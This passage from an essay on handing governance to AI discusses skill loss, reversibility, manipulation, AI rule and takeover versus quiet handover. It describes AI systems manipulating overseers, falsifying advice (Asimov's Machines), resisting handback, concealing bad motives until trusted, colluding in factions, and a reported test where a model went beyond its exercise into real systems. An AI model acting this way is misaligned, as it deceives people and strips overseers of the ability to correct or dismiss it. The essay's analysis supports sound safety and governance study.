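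Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that safety depends on how hospitals manage the change. Doctors who get less practice at spotting growths may pay more attention to parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They say this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and regularly switching the AI off for practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) also proposes regular cases without AI, because a good result with AI may be due to the doctor, the AI or luck.

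This is practical for colonoscopy because hospitals do thousands of similar examinations and can count what doctors find. A budget office could have its analysts draft next year's budget without help each spring and compare their draft with the AI's. It would be much harder for a government that had let AI conduct its diplomacy, since crises are rare and nothing is at stake in a practice negotiation.

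### When AIs might hand decisions back

People might not have to take the decisions back themselves. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests several reasons why AIs in charge might begin a handback:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake by people's own standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was smaller than people thought.
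- They have finished a limited job, such as dealing with a rogue AI or preventing a coup.
- They could finish the job only by becoming more capable or working in unfamiliar conditions, and can't make sure that they would remain trustworthy.
- They discover that their values are wrong, or see bad values spreading among AIs, and are honest enough to step down.

The essay adds that human decision-makers may be safer in some ways, because a thief who copied an AI's weights (the numbers that make it up) could run the copy to predict what the AI would do, which nobody can easily do with a person.

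A limited job seems the most dependable of these reasons for handing back control, because people can say in advance what the job is and when it ends. Stepping down because of bad values is much harder for an AI, since it would have to be reliable on this one point despite being untrustworthy in general. In every case the AIs decide whether to hand back control, so the chance that they will is no substitute for people being able to dismiss them.

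Handback also requires someone to take the decisions back. According to the essay, handback is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions during a handoff. It predicts that people will be busy in the meantime, advising AIs on subjects the AIs haven't mastered, such as philosophy, and explaining what humans want from the future.

One reader replied that institutions can formally survive while losing the competence to take over. People who answer an AI's questions and review its proposals practise judging someone else's solution, but not finding one and carrying it out under pressure. They also hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught them to judge such work. Three analysts in the budget office might write sensible comments on the AI's plans for a decade without having to close a $4 million gap themselves. If the AI does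 well, nothing exposes the loss of skill, and paying people to practise looks increasingly wasteful.

This argument rests on how expertise seems to work, and the Norwegian results give some reason to think people can return to a familiar task after a break. But people might try to take decisions back decades later, when those who knew the task have retired. Keeping the institutions would then help little unless they had kept training people to do the work.

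### Three barriers to reversal

Suppose the council wants to take back control of its budget after ten years. It could fail because nobody knows how to do the work, because the city would suffer too much without the AI, or because the AI resists.

Lost skill is probably the easiest of these to overcome. The council could keep the AI running for two or three years while retired analysts or the AI itself trained new analysts. That would delay the reversal without preventing it, as long as the AI cooperated.

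Economic dependence can stop a city from taking decisions back even if it still has excellent analysts. The AI might by now handle 5,000 transfers and contracts a week. If an analyst can deal with 20 properly, the city would need 250 analysts, and it would have to pay them while the neighbouring city still let an AI run its finances. *The last era of human mistakes* predicts that those who don't take advice from AI will lose power over time to those who do. This would apply to a city that went back to human decisions as much as to one that had never given them up.

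In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how competition can move the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One of his examples is the rise of agriculture. Once farming had fed a much larger population, people could hardly return to hunting and gathering, even if they remembered how, because most of them would have starved. He argues that a world government, strong coordination among states or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop such pressures. With a defender's advantage, a country that became poorer by taking decisions back from AI could still protect itself.

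This barrier is the most serious problem for Davidson's claim that people can respond as problems emerge. Even if everyone understood what had gone wrong, each city or country might still lose too much by reversing it alone. Davidson answers that only a few countries and companies would have to agree. That may be true for the most powerful AI systems, but not for decisions that thousands of employers and local governments have handed over.

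If the AI resists, the council may fail even with skilled staff and plenty of money. Davidson finds it hard to see why people could never coordinate to rein in AIs that weren't seeking power. One of the original paper's co-authors answered that people might knowingly build power-seeking AIs and hand them power, even if they knew how to build other kinds. A company or an army competing with rivals may want an AI that is better at gaining power.

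An AI could also resist without openly disobeying. An AI rewarded for approval, like the one in Oberman's model, could have an incentive to keep the council reliant on it. If it warned that human budgeting would bankrupt the city, a council without skilled analysts would struggle to tell whether the warning was an honest forecast or an attempt to stay in charge.

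## How AI rule could stay benign without force

AIs that ran a whole society might get their way without force most of the time. A council might plan to take back control of its budget from an AI, for example, then drop the plan because the AI warns of bankruptcy. But how AIs would win people's cooperation is a separate question from what would keep their decisions good. A malicious AI might win everybody's cooperation without making a threat, and good intentions might not be enough for an AI to persuade a single household to leave a flood plain.

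### Getting people to go along

Suppose a city's reservoirs are running low and its AI is trying to get residents to use a fifth less water. It could persuade them by publishing the reservoir levels and showing when the taps will run dry. It could offer an incentive, such as a lower price for households that save water. It could change a default by fitting meters that switch off garden sprinklers until the owner switches them back on. Or it could manipulate residents by falsely telling each of them that all their neighbours had already cut back.

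Residents can ignore the reservoir figures, turn down the discount or switch the sprinklers back on, as long as they know about the setting and can afford the ordinary price. The false story, by contrast, works only while they don't know what the AI is doing.

If people had handed over decisions out of laziness, an AI could probably steer much of their behavior through defaults, since most people leave settings alone. Incentives become more worrying when one party controls most of the economy. An AI that allocated all the jobs and housing in a city could offer them only to cooperative residents. It would never have to threaten anyone, but a person who will be homeless unless she cooperates is hardly freer than one who will be fined for refusing.

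### Asimov's Machines

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a world government relies on four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, to plan the economy. The Machines only answer questions, and Stephen Byerley, who coordinates the regions, says there is "no way the Machine can enforce obedience to its dictates". People follow their advice because it has ended war, famine and unemployment.

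Then small things go wrong. The steel industry produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a Spanish mercury mine does badly. Byerley finds that people involved in each case belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose to discredit it. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and make anyone who wants an executive job swear not to belong to it.

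The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he has it backwards. Whenever an executive ignores a Machine's advice, the Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and can adjust its next answer so that his disobedience produces the result it wanted. Disobedience therefore can't explain the failures, and Calvin thinks the Machines caused them. They must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they expect that their own loss would harm it most, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

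One of these opponents, Rama Vrasayana, ran an iodine plant. His Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city and never warned him to modernise. He lost the plant and took a lesser job with the competitor. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, insisted the Machine had given him different figures the first time, and resigned. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about the steel error, it replied only that "the matter admits of no explanation". Calvin guessed the truth would hurt people's pride.

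In the story, only a human proposes coercion, and the Machines' method is gentler than his. But if Calvin is right, they use manipulation rather than persuasion, because Villafranca trusted figures that his adviser had falsified. He also had nobody to appeal to, because nobody knew that the Machine had acted against him. The official in charge of the Tropics calls his Machine "just a convenience" that his region could do without if it had to.

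Asimov makes the arrangement look safer than it would be by stipulating that the Machines can't err and can't pursue anything except humanity's good. Byerley can't confirm either point, because the Machines designed themselves over ten generations and no human can check their circuits. A Machine that aimed only to stay in power would have ruined the same critics and given the same non-answer about steel.

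### The committee that stopped objecting

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's forecasting group published in 2025, many superintelligent AIs work for the United States under a human Oversight Committee. The AIs obey the committee, as instructed. By July 2028 they have negotiated and carried out a complex treaty with China's AI, and the committee raises no objections. Whenever it objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, and its members eventually agreed that they had wasted everyone's time.

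As far as we can tell from the scenario, nobody deceives the committee. But its approval stops being a useful check once the AIs can win any argument. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and the AIs convince the committee to accept 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. Out of every 1,000 proposals, the committee would approve 495 good ones and 475 bad ones. Only 51% of what it approved would be good, barely better than if it had chosen at random. The public would be safe only if the AIs rarely made bad proposals.

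One test for telling advice from manipulation is whether it would still work if people knew exactly how the adviser was influencing them. The reservoir figures would pass this test, while the false story about the neighbours and the Machines' treatment of Villafranca would fail it. The committee's case is harder to judge, because every argument it heard may have been true, and its members may have known that the AIs had picked the most convincing ones. Even people who know that an adviser is selecting evidence may be unable to think of what it left out.

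A committee could protect itself better by having a different AI argue against each proposal. If members nearly always sided with whichever AI spoke last, they would learn that they weren't judging the arguments on their merits. They could also ask for predictions, such as how many data centres each country would have a year after signing the treaty, and count how often these came true.

One reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* thinks a superintelligence could manipulate the public into any political outcome without breaking a law, which would make voting almost meaningless. Others replied that an AI might choose not to, that several AIs could police one another's persuasion, and that it might be easier to move people towards things they would approve of on reflection than towards arbitrary goals. The last reply would be very reassuring if true, but advertisers and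 political movements often lead people to do things they later regret, so people don't seem to resist bad persuasion reliably.

### Those who won't go along

An AI government might prevent many assaults by treating addiction early, settling disputes before they turn violent and building cars that can't be driven at pedestrians. Some people would still attack others, and because information and discounts wouldn't stop an attack under way, somebody would have to restrain them.

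No large society has managed without government force. Medieval Iceland came close. It had laws and courts for about three centuries but no police, so a man who won his case had to enforce the judgment himself, often with armed friends. AI rule without any coercion therefore seems unrealistic. More plausibly, AIs could gain and keep their position without using force against their opponents, while police went on arresting violent people under published laws.

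People who refuse AI rule peacefully are easier to accommodate. If a farmer ignores the AI's advice and gets a poor harvest, the government can leave her alone. If she refuses to sell land that the city wants for a reservoir, a rich government can offer her ten times its value. If she still refuses, it can build the reservoir on a worse site. It could even stop collecting taxes and live on the income from machines it owns. However, Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that doesn't need its citizens' money has less reason to look after them. Renouncing force against people like the farmer would cost money, but a society that AI had made much richer could probably afford it.

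Somebody building a dangerous rival AI is a much harder case, since leaving them alone could be disastrous. The mildest remedies are economic. Chip makers could refuse to supply the project, and other countries could offer its builders a share of the benefits from a safer one. But a country with its own chip factories might turn down every offer, and then the only choices left would be to accept the danger or use sabotage, blockade or war.

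Any AI able to stop every rival project could presumably also stop every opposition party. A government that otherwise avoided force might still need this power, and it is the one citizens would have most reason to fear.

### Whether democracy could survive

*By Strong Default* argues that a superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Democracy depends on a balance in which no single person can do too much damage. In the essay's example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to give up control, DARPA can refuse, and Congress has even fewer ways to respond than the president. Democracy then lasts only as long as whoever controls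 the AI allows it to.

One reader replied that DARPA's staff would probably hand the system to the government voluntarily, and that officials would step in before it became so powerful. The reader pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, didn't take over the country. But Oppenheimer, like Duvenaud's general without a robot army, would have needed many other people to go along with him, and someone with a superintelligence wouldn't. The same reader worried that the more than 95% of people who aren't American would have no say, even if the system's builders handed it to the American government.

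One of the two ways the essay suggests democracy might survive is for AI to improve slowly, with control spread widely at every stage, so that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. The essay argues that this seems unlikely, because the best systems need supercomputers and developers have good reasons not to share their systems. Giving powerful AI to everyone would also make it easier to misuse.

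Alternatively, the AI could protect democracy by refusing orders that violated people's liberties. Laws could require developers to train it this way and to let outsiders inspect the training. But if nobody could order the AI to stop protecting democracy, nobody could correct its designers' mistakes either. The AI might also prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government. A reader suggested first building an AI that accepts correction and ordering it to design the protective one. Someone answered that people would then have to trust the first AI instead.

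The argument works best if one developer gets far ahead before anybody can react. If several developers stay within a few months of one another, the result would probably be messier, with governments and companies still able to block one another's plans. But even that balance would depend on a few dozen people and their AIs, making it much less secure than one among millions of voters, workers and soldiers.

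### Verifying good motives

If nobody can defeat or dismiss an AI ruler, people depend heavily on its motives. Developers try to train AIs to have good motives, then look for bad ones by testing the AIs, studying their internal workings and monitoring what they do. These checks could fail in an obvious way if an AI behaves well because it suspects somebody is watching.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how one developer now argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in all situations. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It acknowledges that the models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities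 or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic was slightly less confident than in its previous report, and raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

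That may be good enough for a coding assistant, but it gives almost no support for putting an AI in charge of a country. A ruler would need much greater abilities, which would remove the main reason for thinking it safe. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything.

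People would need an AI ruler to stay within limits that nobody physically enforces, and recent tests also give reasons for caution. Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet connection on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, so ordinary users wouldn't have met quite the same system.

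Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had mistakenly told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for it. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the batch containing the fourth case.

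In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed security lapses and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both faults would be dangerous in a ruler. An official told to end a housing shortage who convinces himself that the planning laws don't apply can do great damage without wanting power for its own sake.

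Outsiders also can't yet check such systems properly. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative from the published report to avoid helping competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a company and the evaluators it chose can disagree about this, citizens who see only the redacted version have little chance of verifying an AI's motives.

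### Several AIs checking one another

People could divide power among several AIs, so that no single one had to be trustworthy. One might manage the treasury while others audited the accounts and controlled the police. Suppose there are five AIs and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a plot against people. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five would join is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the five are copies of one model, they will probably all be willing or all refuse, so the chance is close to 10%.

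Real AIs would probably be somewhere in between. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses scenarios he worked through with Kokotajlo and others. He expects perhaps three to ten companies to train the most capable models, with every copy of a model sharing roughly the same values. AIs might then form one faction per company. The factions could make treaties, as countries do, and leave people out of them.

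The post compares people's position to that of Native Americans, who lost their wars with European settlers but now have the same legal rights as other Americans. They are protected partly because other minorities would fear for their own rights if the government took away Native Americans' rights. AIs with many different values might similarly hesitate to rob humans, in case they were next. But for long periods, European settlers readily agreed to respect one another's property while taking native land, and AIs could easily agree to respect one another's property while taking humans'.

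Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that partly misaligned AIs would keep to a shared legal order that protected people. He thought training AIs to have more varied values might help a little. Such checks therefore seem most useful when at least some of the AIs care about people, because those AIs could expose a plot and side with humans.

### Making peace pay better than conquest

If AIs had the legal freedoms that Barnett proposes, they might gain more from trade than from an attempted takeover, which could fail and get them shut down.

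The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this idea in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* with a standard model of war. Two sides are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d and the winner takes the rest. A side that wins with probability p can expect p × (1 − d) from fighting. If the sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

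Trade strengthens the case for peace because war between trading partners would destroy more. If war would destroy half of what the two sides could divide, each could expect only a quarter of the original total from fighting, so both would accept many more ways of dividing it. This is one reason Goldstein proposes giving AIs property and contract rights.

People and AIs could still fail to make peace if they disagreed about who would win a war. Suppose AIs believe they have an 80% chance of winning, while people think the odds are even. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, the AIs will demand at least 64% of the original total and people will offer at most 60%. Such disagreements seem likely, because nobody has ever fought such a war and nobody can tell from AI test scores who would win one.

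A more serious problem is that AIs keep getting stronger. Suppose people and AIs have 1 unit to divide this decade and another the next. A war now would give the winner both units but destroy a fifth of each. People have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 5% chance in the next decade. If they fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each decade, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this decade. In the next, AIs could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from a war and would accept no less, which leaves people with at most 0.24. People can therefore get at most 1.24 from peace, so they do better by attacking first.

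Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AIs promised people half of everything in the next decade, but by then nothing would force the AIs to keep their promise. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AIs improve, because sudden jumps in power are the most dangerous. He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight one another. Ordinary elections wouldn't work well, since an AI could make 100 million copies of itself to win a close vote.

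Wars are also harder to limit when the two sides have little in common. Human armies often spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AIs might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would at least have a border to respect.

All this applies only to AIs about as powerful as humanity. Goldstein says the model no longer applies when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of everything, they could demand about 98% of the total.

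Barnett argues that peace need not rely on human strength, because each generation of AIs will become obsolete and so has a reason to uphold laws that protect the old and weak from the new and strong. This seems to be his best argument for peace between very unequal parties. But this incentive would protect people only if AIs saw robbing humans as a precedent for robbing outdated AIs, and they could avoid setting that precedent by passing a law that protected only AIs.

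### Powers that people keep

A constitution could reserve certain decisions for people, such as commanding the police, changing the AI's goals and shutting it down. It could also make the AI's authority expire every five years unless citizens voted to renew it. Laziness would then protect people, because the AI would lose its powers if nobody bothered to vote. Renewal could still become a formality, like the signatures in the budget office.

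Rost discusses the dictatorship of the Roman Republic, an emergency office that carried nearly unlimited authority but lasted at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. He could have tried to stay, but other Romans expected him to leave and could have punished him for refusing. Modern governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency, when citizens and courts stopped insisting that those powers end. Citizens might be unable to punish a superintelligent AI that kept its power.

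People could also have a right to leave. AI rulers of cities might then have to govern well to keep their residents. Pettit's point about leaving applies here, since the right is worth little if every other place has the same kind of ruler. Those who left would need land, electricity and some way to defend themselves, and they would probably depend on their former ruler to respect their borders. Even a kind ruler might refuse to let a group leave if it wanted to build its own superintelligence without supervision.

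Like the power to dismiss an AI, these protections would work only while people could still run things for themselves.

### A test with six parts

Rost judges whether an AI should govern more systematically, using six conditions from political theory and AI safety research. He rejects any proposal that fails even one. He applies the conditions to a fairly modest form of AI rule, in which a single superintelligence has one limited job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it regularly. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

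| Condition | What it requires | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Accountability | It reveals its reasoning, answers for it and can face penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
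| Non-domination | People can effectively challenge its decisions | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might repair it |

Whether the failure on legitimacy can be fixed depends on why people can't follow the AI's reasoning. If they only lack the tools to read it, researchers might one day build those tools. But if the reasoning is too complex for any human mind, seeing all of it wouldn't help. Rost expects the second problem, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of its advantage over them. Reformers would normally address domination by changing the institution's rules or replacing its officials, but neither would help much if the gap in ability itself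 put people at the AI's mercy.

Subsidiarity fails because the AI's limited job would tend to grow. Legislatures that saw it do well could vote to give it more work, as the city did with its budget. It might exceed its powers in a pandemic or a financial crash, and people grateful for the result could approve this afterwards. Or it could argue, perhaps correctly, that it can't enforce a weapons treaty without also supervising the factories that make the weapons. To block these routes in turn, Rost suggests a constitution that makes it hard to vote the AI new powers, crisis rules that governments agree on in advance, and an independent body that rules on where the AI's job ends. He also suggests using several AIs that check one another, so that society keeps running if one breaks down. This might also reduce domination.

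Ordinary institutions can usually fall short on legitimacy, accountability or non-domination without failing on the other two. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. With a superintelligence, all three conditions would depend on whether human overseers could judge what the AI was doing, and all three would fail if the overseers couldn't. More committees, audits and appeals would help little if the people running them couldn't judge it either.

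Rost considers the objection that his test is rigged, since conditions written for humans governing humans will obviously exclude something far cleverer. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, while a secret algorithm that American courts used in sentencing did poorly on legitimacy. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the failures on legitimacy and non-domination follow almost directly from assuming that the AI is vastly superior. Someone who cares only about results could drop both conditions.

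But if an AI understands better than anyone whether crime figures capture what people mean by safety, people who judge it by its results might have to ask the AI itself whether it is doing well. Rost therefore suggests restricting AI authority to areas where people can assess the outcome for themselves. Residents could easily tell whether an AI had kept the water running through a drought, but would find it much harder to tell whether it had been right to sign a treaty to prevent a war that only it had seen coming.

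## Is a quiet handover better or worse than a forceful takeover?

Most people would probably rather lose power to AI systems slowly and peacefully than by force. That preference would be easy to defend if the two were equally likely, because a takeover could kill a great many people and a handover need not kill anyone. But a quiet handover may be far more likely, and it could be harder to recognise, so it could be the greater danger even though it is the milder outcome.

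### Three ways to lose power

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that could happen to people as AI systems gain power:

- *Domination*, in a sense close to Pettit's: AIs hold illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

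People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs settle the rest of the Milky Way. People might then live well and govern their own planet, but have no say in nearly everything else that happens in the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

AIs can also become more powerful without making anyone weaker. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients can do more than before. Anyone who argues that powerful AIs would disempower people therefore has to explain why people would lose power when AIs gain it. Bales examines two explanations.

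AIs might want to control people to use their labour or to avoid being shut down. Bales points out that this motive may exist only in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Weaker AIs couldn't control people, and much stronger ones would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. Even inside the zone, force makes sense only if it works better than trade. An AI might also control people for a while, then leave them alone once its abilities had grown beyond the zone.

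AIs might also take resources that people need. How much they take depends on their goals. A trading system that has to give one piece of advice within the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, can always use more. In the extreme case, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Such an AI could ruin people even if it had no need for them and no reason to fear them.

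Bales was writing about AIs that actively seize power, but the problem of resources seems just as serious if AIs buy what they want, since Duvenaud's family loses its acre either way. The wish to control people should be weaker after a handover, because AIs that people have already put in charge don't have to threaten anyone to stay switched on. So a takeover is more likely to involve active domination, but either outcome could leave people disenfranchised. Whether people are incapacitated depends mostly on what the AIs want. Bales thinks the worst forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI, for which the existing arguments are speculative.

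### The two outcomes measure by measure

| Measure | Quiet handover | Forceful takeover | Who gives it much weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths | Probably few | Anything from none to everyone | Barnett, who objects to violence |
| Chance to notice and respond | Years, but no clear alarm | A clear alarm, but perhaps only days | Davidson |
| Reversibility | The AIs may help, but going back could be costly | The AIs resist | Pettit and Sparrow |
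| Consent | Partial, and doubtful under competition | None | Barnett, though he settles for lawful transfer |
| Power among people | A few owners may keep a lot | Everyone probably loses it together | Davidson and Greenblatt |
| State of the world after decades | Depends on the AIs' aims and on competition | Depends on the AIs' aims | Kulveit and colleagues, who fear it, and Bentham's Bulldog, who has hopes for it |

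The handover clearly does better on deaths and consent. The other measures are closer than they look.

Suppose a city's AI locks the council out of its accounts overnight. Everyone would recognize the emergency by morning, but the AI may already control whatever they would need to respond. If the council instead drifts into dependence over eight years, it has a chance to change course each year, but each year somebody can reasonably point out that the city's budget has never been healthier. Davidson counts the extra years as a large advantage, and they are one if people use them. A failed takeover attempt might alarm other governments into acting, while a gradual handover may never produce such an alarming event.

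A forceful takeover would be easier to reverse in one respect, because people wouldn't yet have forgotten how to govern themselves. Germany occupied Norway from 1940 until May 1945, and Norwegians elected a new parliament that October. Many of the politicians and officials were still there, and voters remembered how elections worked. After a long handover, lost skills and economic dependence could make it hard for people to govern themselves again, even if the AIs wanted to return control. But Norway had allies who defeated Germany, and nobody would be left to free people if AIs had conquered the whole world. The advantage would also disappear if the AIs stayed in power for a century, because everyone who remembered self-government would be dead.

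A forceful takeover can also be better than a handover if we judge by how equally power is shared among people. An AI that conquered everyone would leave a billionaire and a bus driver about equally powerless, whereas after a handover a few owners might command AIs that nobody else could resist. Whether that would be better than a takeover depends on the owners. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

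How AIs come to power doesn't determine how they will use it decades later. AIs that took over by force might still let people live comfortably, while AIs that people gladly appointed might drive up land prices until people can't afford anywhere to live.

### Survivors without power

Death toll can be a misleading way to compare a takeover with a handover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and the disempowerment of survivors. A war with AIs might kill billions and still leave the survivors able to rebuild and govern themselves, while a handover that killed nobody might permanently leave eight billion people without influence.

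The same analysis requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain what would block every realistic way for people to regain influence. Delegating a great deal to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still change the arrangement. Even a century without influence wouldn't prove that they could never regain it.

Even people who think a powerless humanity would have lost almost everything have a reason to rank extinction as worse, because extinction rules out any recovery. Experts could be wrong that disempowered people will never recover, since the AIs might change their minds or break down.

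But concentrating only on violent catastrophes would leave out part of the risk. Let P(C) be the probability of a catastrophe such as a violent takeover, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent endings if the catastrophe happens. Then:

chance of a permanent ending = P(C) × (1 − Q) + chance of a permanent ending without such a catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 10% and Q is 60%. The violent route then contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total is 9%, and more than half of it comes from the quiet route.

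### What a seizure of power reveals about an AI

People have more reason to fear an AI that took over a country by breaking into the government's systems than one that parliament appointed, even if both have governed identically so far. The first AI's developers presumably tried to train it not to do such things, so the takeover shows that their training failed, while the appointed AI has given no such sign.

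Davidson makes part of this argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note. He compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to do so. Like Bentham's Bulldog, he expects future AIs to be nicer than people on average, but an AI that takes over is probably worse than the average AI. He is also less certain about the values of future AIs than about those of people, so the worst AIs could be very bad.

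He then argues that a takeover would be strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it decent aims. An AI with excellent aims might still seize power to achieve them, and whether it does depends mostly on whether it respects the law, other people's property and its instructions. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one, partly because people who grab power are more likely to be vengeful or sadistic. However, he acknowledges that developers may increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward productivity more than kindness, and that such AIs might waste much of the future if they took over.

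We thus learn a good deal about an AI if it seizes power, but perhaps very little if it accepts power peacefully. In an invented example, 1,000 AIs could each take over, and 100 of them have bad motives. Half of the bad ones seize power, as do 1% of the 900 good ones. Of those 59 AIs, 50 (85%) are bad. Of the 941 that don't seize power, 50 (about 5%) are bad, which is about half the rate among all 1,000.

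Now suppose the bad AIs are patient and expect people to put them in charge within a few years, so only 5 of the 100 seize power. Of the 986 AIs that don't, 95 (9.6%) are bad. That is barely below the 10% that were bad at the outset, so people have learned almost nothing from the AIs' good behaviour.

The more readily people delegate decisions to AI, the more reason a bad AI has to wait instead of seizing power. A lazy society might therefore see fewer takeover attempts and wrongly conclude that its AIs were safe.

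A handover also selects some AIs over others, since companies and voters will tend to promote the ones that make money and please people. Honest, capable AIs would do well by that standard, but so would skilled manipulators. A handover is more reassuring if the AIs must first pass tests that a patient, badly motivated AI would have trouble passing, but nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable.

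### Dying out happily

*A gentle apocalypse*, a short online essay, describes a takeover without nearly everything that makes one frightening. AI systems learn to run the economy by themselves, and everybody gets what they need without working. Games and artificial companions suit each person so well that people find other humans tiresome. They still feel they ought to have real children, but only about as strongly as they feel they ought to eat healthier food. In the end humans "peacefully and happily die off", and the AI systems that learned from their wishes carry on.

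The essayist compares AI systems to children who look after an ageing parent and then inherit. Human children sometimes murder their parents for the throne and the family line continues anyway, so the essayist suggests it might not matter much if AI systems rebelled instead of waiting to inherit.

One reader replied that, by this logic, no genocide or famine ever mattered, because someone always survived to carry on. The essayist agreed that violent transitions cause suffering but wondered whether that suffering would seem so important over a long enough time. The reader's argument is stronger, because people killed in a rebellion would lose decades they wanted to live, whatever happened afterwards. But it doesn't apply to a gentle handover, in which everyone lives out a full life.

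Readers also doubted that the AI systems would really be heirs. One pointed out that an AI could understand human values in great detail and still care about something else. The essayist answered that the scenario assumes the best possible outcome and treats the systems as statistical models without interests of their own. Treating them this way weakens the comparison with children. If the systems can't enjoy or care about anything, they can't benefit from what humanity leaves them.

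The same reader also worried that an AI could pretend to be benign for so long that there might be no people left to notice when it stopped.

The objection that many people want children is stronger than it looks. If couples have one child on average, each generation is half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But suppose 1% of them, 80 million people, belong to groups in which couples have three children. If their descendants do the same, these groups grow by half each generation and number about 10 billion after 12 generations. The essay mentions that some minor factions might limit AI in their communities, and those factions could become most of humanity. For everyone to die out, something would have to keep drawing their children away or leave them too little land to live on.

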